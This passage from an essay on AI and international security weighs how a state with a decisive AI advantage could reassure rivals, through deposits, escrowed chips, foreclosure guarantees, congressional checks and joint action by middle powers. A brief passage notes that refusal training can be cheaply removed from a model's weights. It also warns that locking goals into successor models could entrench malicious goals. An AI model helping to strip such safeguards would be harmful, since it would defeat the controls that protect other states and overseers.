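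The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Voters replace governments, and officials who once had modest aims may develop larger ones as dominance becomes achievable. Nobody has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so no official has a record of behaving well with one. Adversaries may therefore assume the worst about how a leading state would use it.

Rival states don't need complete reassurance. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Each doubt makes it easier to persuade them that waiting is safer than war.

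### What a penalty has to outweigh

An example based on Patell and Guest's model shows which promises an adversary should believe. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from exploiting a decisive advantage, and a restrained government would gain nothing. The adversary would lose 150 if the leading state exploited its advantage, and each side would lose 30 in a preventive war. Continued peace is worth zero to everyone.

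The leading state could commit itself to restraint by making a promise that it would be penalized for breaking. The penalty deters only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100. With a penalty of 60, it would still come out 40 ahead, so the adversary has no reason to trust it. With a penalty of 120, it would lose 20 and should keep the promise even if it dislikes it. The penalty also has to be likely. If others have only a 50% chance of enforcing a penalty of 120, the expected penalty is 60, which is again too little.

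Most penalties of this kind depend on reputation, which Patell and Guest doubt would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments normally hold a state to its word because they will deal with it again, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care. It would still lose something by becoming a tyrant when it could have been admired, but the loss would probably be less than 100.

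The leading state might try to prove its good intentions by immediately accepting a large sunk cost, a loss it can't recover however it behaves later. Sunk costs work badly here because an aggressive state would accept a larger loss than a restrained one. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the same war and also keep its chance to gain 100. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so the adversary learns nothing from seeing the state accept it.

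Instalment costs have the same defect. These are future costs that a state commits to paying whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. An aggressive state would pay these too and wait for its opportunity.

Reducible costs are more promising because the state pays first and gets the money back by behaving well. If it deposits 120 and forfeits the deposit by exploiting its advantage, exploitation leaves it 20 worse off, just as with a broken promise, but the penalty no longer depends on voters or foreign opinion. A deposit of this size gives restrained and aggressive governments the same reason to behave, so the adversary gets the assurance it needs even though the deposit doesn't reveal which kind of government it faces.

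If the penalty is too small for that, the adversary has to rely on the leading state's character. It would lose 30 for certain by attacking, and 150 by waiting if the leading state turned aggressive. It should therefore wait only if it puts the chance of aggression at 20% or less (30 ÷ 150). In the earlier example, each election had a 5% chance of producing a hostile government, so the risk would pass 20% at the fifth election (1 − 0.95⁵ is about 23%). But if the adversary thought the leading state had only a 50% chance of gaining the advantage, it could tolerate a 40% chance that the state would turn aggressive after gaining it.

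### Making exploitation impossible

The leading state could also try to remove its own option to dominate others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One version would ensure that the state's AI systems could not design overwhelming weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Another would leave them able to do these things but make them refuse, even when the state's own officials asked.

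If a guarantee like this worked, it would satisfy Pettit better than any penalty, since nobody needs a check on a power that no longer exists. But it is very hard to achieve. Developers still can't make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Other governments would have to verify the behaviour of every advanced model they knew about and be confident that there were no secret ones. That might mean tracking most of the computing power in the country.

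Even a model that refused all military work could help discover a new material or energy source that weapons designers then used, or help build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider making each model pass the guarantee on to the next, but they see dangers in that. Developers need to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be harmful, and a technique for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in malicious goals.

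### Measures within one country

The table applies both questions to Patell and Guest's main practical proposals and to two kinds of joint action by other states. The answers are inferences from the argument so far.

| Measure | Makes abuse less likely? | Gives other states a check they control? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises and diplomacy | A little | No |
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | Somewhat, if models comply | Only if others can inspect models and block changes |
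| Approval by Congress before a first strike | Yes, for attacks the law covers | No |
| Chips held abroad as a deposit | Yes, if the loss exceeds the gain | Yes, if the host can seize them |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | Yes, if they make up most of the arsenal | Partly, through inspection |
| Automatic penalties | Yes, if detection is reliable | Yes, if others can trigger them |
| Joint testing by other states | A little | Partly, because it gives them information |
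| Joint action by suppliers | Yes, while the leading state needs them | Yes |

Diplomatic statements are easy to make, so adversaries will discount most of them. Patell and Guest still value regular meetings because these give adversaries fresh evidence about a government whose aims may be changing. The meetings also let the United States find out whether anyone believes its assurances while it can still offer stronger ones.

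A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents, so that a model would hesitate to help overthrow a foreign government. They think the rule would be a useful signal even if officials could get around it fairly easily. The government could make that harder by auditing any removal of the rule, limiting who may use models without it, and requiring a public process for changes. These measures would slow changes and make more people aware of them. But American officials and companies would still write the specification, and foreigners would learn of a change only if someone told them.

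The United States could also design chips that block particular dangerous capabilities, though the technology may take several years to develop.

Domestic institutions could slow an aggressive president. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, which Patell and Guest define as an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording of that requirement would matter. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI system that disabled a country's defences in an afternoon might meet neither condition. The rules on covert action leave another gap. The president must normally notify the intelligence committees of Congress before such action begins, but can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders or delay it and explain later. Congress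 could replace the vague deadline for delayed notice with a fixed one.

The Pentagon could likewise give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes and promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest warn that such an announcement might frighten adversaries by suggesting that the weapons were coming.

These checks offer some protection, because members of Congress can obstruct a president in ways that foreign diplomats can't. But Americans control them, and foreigners are in the most danger when most Americans support the abuse.

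### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals would give others more leverage over the leading state. They admit that these proposals are well outside current American policy, and that it is far from obvious the United States should accept them.

One way to make restraint credible is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would lose by breaking its commitment. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the commitment. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that the United States could use without ever taking it back. The United States could house many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, while the host kept the ability to seize or destroy them.

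The deposit could become too small as AI progresses. A deposit worth 120 would deter the United States from breaking its commitment for a gain of 100, but not for a gain of 300. To avoid this, the deposit could grow with the American economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might also try to take the deposit back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the deposited chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone, so the United States would have to attack the host and the other target at the same time.

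Escrow is attractive to moderate cosmopolitans because the hosts could include small countries that pose no military threat and so would otherwise get little from American self-interest. Patell and Guest don't discuss this advantage. Several hosts would be better than one, because a single host might depend on American protection and be afraid to act.

Another proposal, from the engineer Eric Drexler, is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. It would reassure adversaries only if such weapons made up most of the arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors. A government might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and its enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. During negotiations, each side would be tempted to propose tests that it secretly knew how to cheat. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down when it enters a particular country's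 airspace, would be easier to agree on and harder to fool.

Automatic degradation reverses this mechanism. If good evidence showed that the United States had struck first, a switch might cut power to its most important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a political version. Any participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. It gave these middle-sized states real control, but over a country much weaker than the states backing the sanctions. A leading state would be far harder to punish, and it would reasonably fear faked evidence.

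### Checks that other states hold

Pettit starts from the perspective of weaker states. He thinks peoples can be free only within an international order that defines and protects each people's sovereign liberties. This order would need agencies, and an agency powerful enough to protect weak states might also dominate them. To prevent this, he proposes that its members work out standards they can all recognise, which he calls global public reasons, and that the agency adopt only goals and procedures that fit those standards. He also thinks the agency should not intervene in a country on the basis of an ideal that many members dispute.

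An AI inspectorate built on these lines could investigate an attack on another country's power grid, because almost every government says it respects sovereignty. Its inspectors could not close a laboratory just because they disliked the country's economic system. This limit would also protect the leading state. That may matter in practice, since Patell and Guest worry that adversaries could use commitment devices to extract unreasonable concessions.

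Pettit argues that one reason a powerful state might listen is that most states claim to want a world of free peoples, and a state that openly acts against this aim loses esteem and influence. He allows that the claim is often hypocritical. This pressure is useful now, but a decisive advantage would weaken this kind of pressure most.

He also recognises that strong states may sway international bodies. Only five countries have permanent seats on the Security Council, for example. Weaker states may therefore need to combine against stronger ones instead of relying on such bodies.

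Take the earlier case of a leading state that would gain 10 if a smaller country repealed a law. Suppose three other countries supply equipment that its AI industry needs, and the state would lose 4 for each one that refused to sell. One refusal would not be enough to deter it, but three would. Each supplier would prefer the others to make the sacrifice, so they would need to agree on their response beforehand and make it embarrassing to back out.

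The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML are real examples of such suppliers. But the Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China partly because of American pressure, which suggests that a country can control an important part of the supply chain and still find it hard to use that control against the leading state.

### What middle powers have done together

Middle powers are countries that have considerable resources but cannot compete alone with the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep a meaningful degree of choice in technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that more of them now see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help.

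Their joint efforts have grown more specific. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Within a day, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had supported it, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that they wanted governments to share incident reports.

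Neither the United States nor China joined, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questions whether such rules could be effective without them. Their absence is serious because those two countries contain most of what the body would inspect.

At a United Nations meeting two days after the launch, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats from AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the capabilities of advanced models. Such systems could help a country learn what a leading state's AI can do before that AI is used against it.

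On 9 November 2026, nine governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, though not Google or Meta. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and develop rapid incident alerts. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised to disclose known risks and maintain ways to shut their models down.

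Sierra Leone could benefit from access to comparable test results, since it could hardly produce them alone. But the declaration concentrates on misuse and loss of control, and does not mention the danger of a state using AI to dominate others. It sets no penalties, and developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and keep control of the shutdown mechanisms. If the American government ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to withhold a finding or cut off a country, the companies' signatures would give foreigners little protection.

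The signatories could make testing a stronger check by agreeing to supply equipment and land only for AI projects that their own experts had been allowed to test. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking equipment, and other members could offer sites for data centres. The signatories could also agree to stop supplying these if a government used the resulting AI to coerce another country. This would be expensive for them, and the leading state might retaliate. It would also work only while that state still needed their equipment and land, so they would have to agree before its lead became much larger.
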